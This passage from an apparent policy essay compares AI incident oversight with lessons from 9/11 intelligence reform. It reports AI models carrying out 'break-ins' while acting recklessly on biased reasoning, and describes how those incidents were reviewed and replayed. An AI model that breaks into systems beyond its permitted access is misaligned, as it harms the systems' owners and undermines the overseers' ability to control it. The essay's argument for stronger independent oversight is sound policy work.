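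Most of the evidence about an AI model belongs to its developer, whereas in 2001 most of the evidence belonged to the government. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent review. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity and that they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, put the period at one week. Under either limit, the reviewers could not investigate the May sightings. Anthropic later gave METR much wider access, including to records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents, but that was also the company's choice.

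Better sharing among agencies would not solve this problem. The lesson of 2001 that still applies is that whoever must decide needs a right to see the evidence, and in AI that right has to cover evidence held by the companies. It should also allow for a second reviewer. In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An overseer who had seen only the July account would have drawn the wrong lesson.

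Unlike Al Qaeda, AI companies can lobby the agencies that oversee them. They also advise officials, draft bills and sell their products to the government. Their influence does not always weaken the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a company asking for stricter ones. But if one person leads oversight, companies have only that person to persuade, so the case for overlap is stronger than it was in counterterrorism. The people with overlapping duties must have different employers and sources of funding. Journalists cannot easily provide an independent check in California, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text on CounselStack.

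The scarcity of experts is a reason to limit duplication. The 9/11 Commission's objection to spreading experienced analysts too thinly applies more strongly to AI, because a testing office has to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. A government should duplicate tests only where the second team has a skill the first lacks. More agencies can read the same incident reports, since that takes less technical skill.

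Models also change much faster than agencies. Congress took more than three years to reorganize intelligence after the attacks, and the DNI's powers were still in dispute two decades later. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access acceptable in its tests and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." A law that fixed a single test or threshold could become outdated in months. The lessons that transfer best concern rules that officials can change quickly, such as who is responsible for a case, how soon that person must answer and where disagreements go. Arnold and Llerena similarly want regulators to have narrow authority to update what companies must report.

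AI overseers can rerun an incident, whereas intelligence analysts could not replay January 2000 to see whether a different cable would have led the FBI to the hijackers. Anthropic restarted its models from different points in the recorded break-ins, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they still attacked. With access to the models and records, two overseers could analyze the same incident separately and find out why they disagree before a more serious incident occurs.
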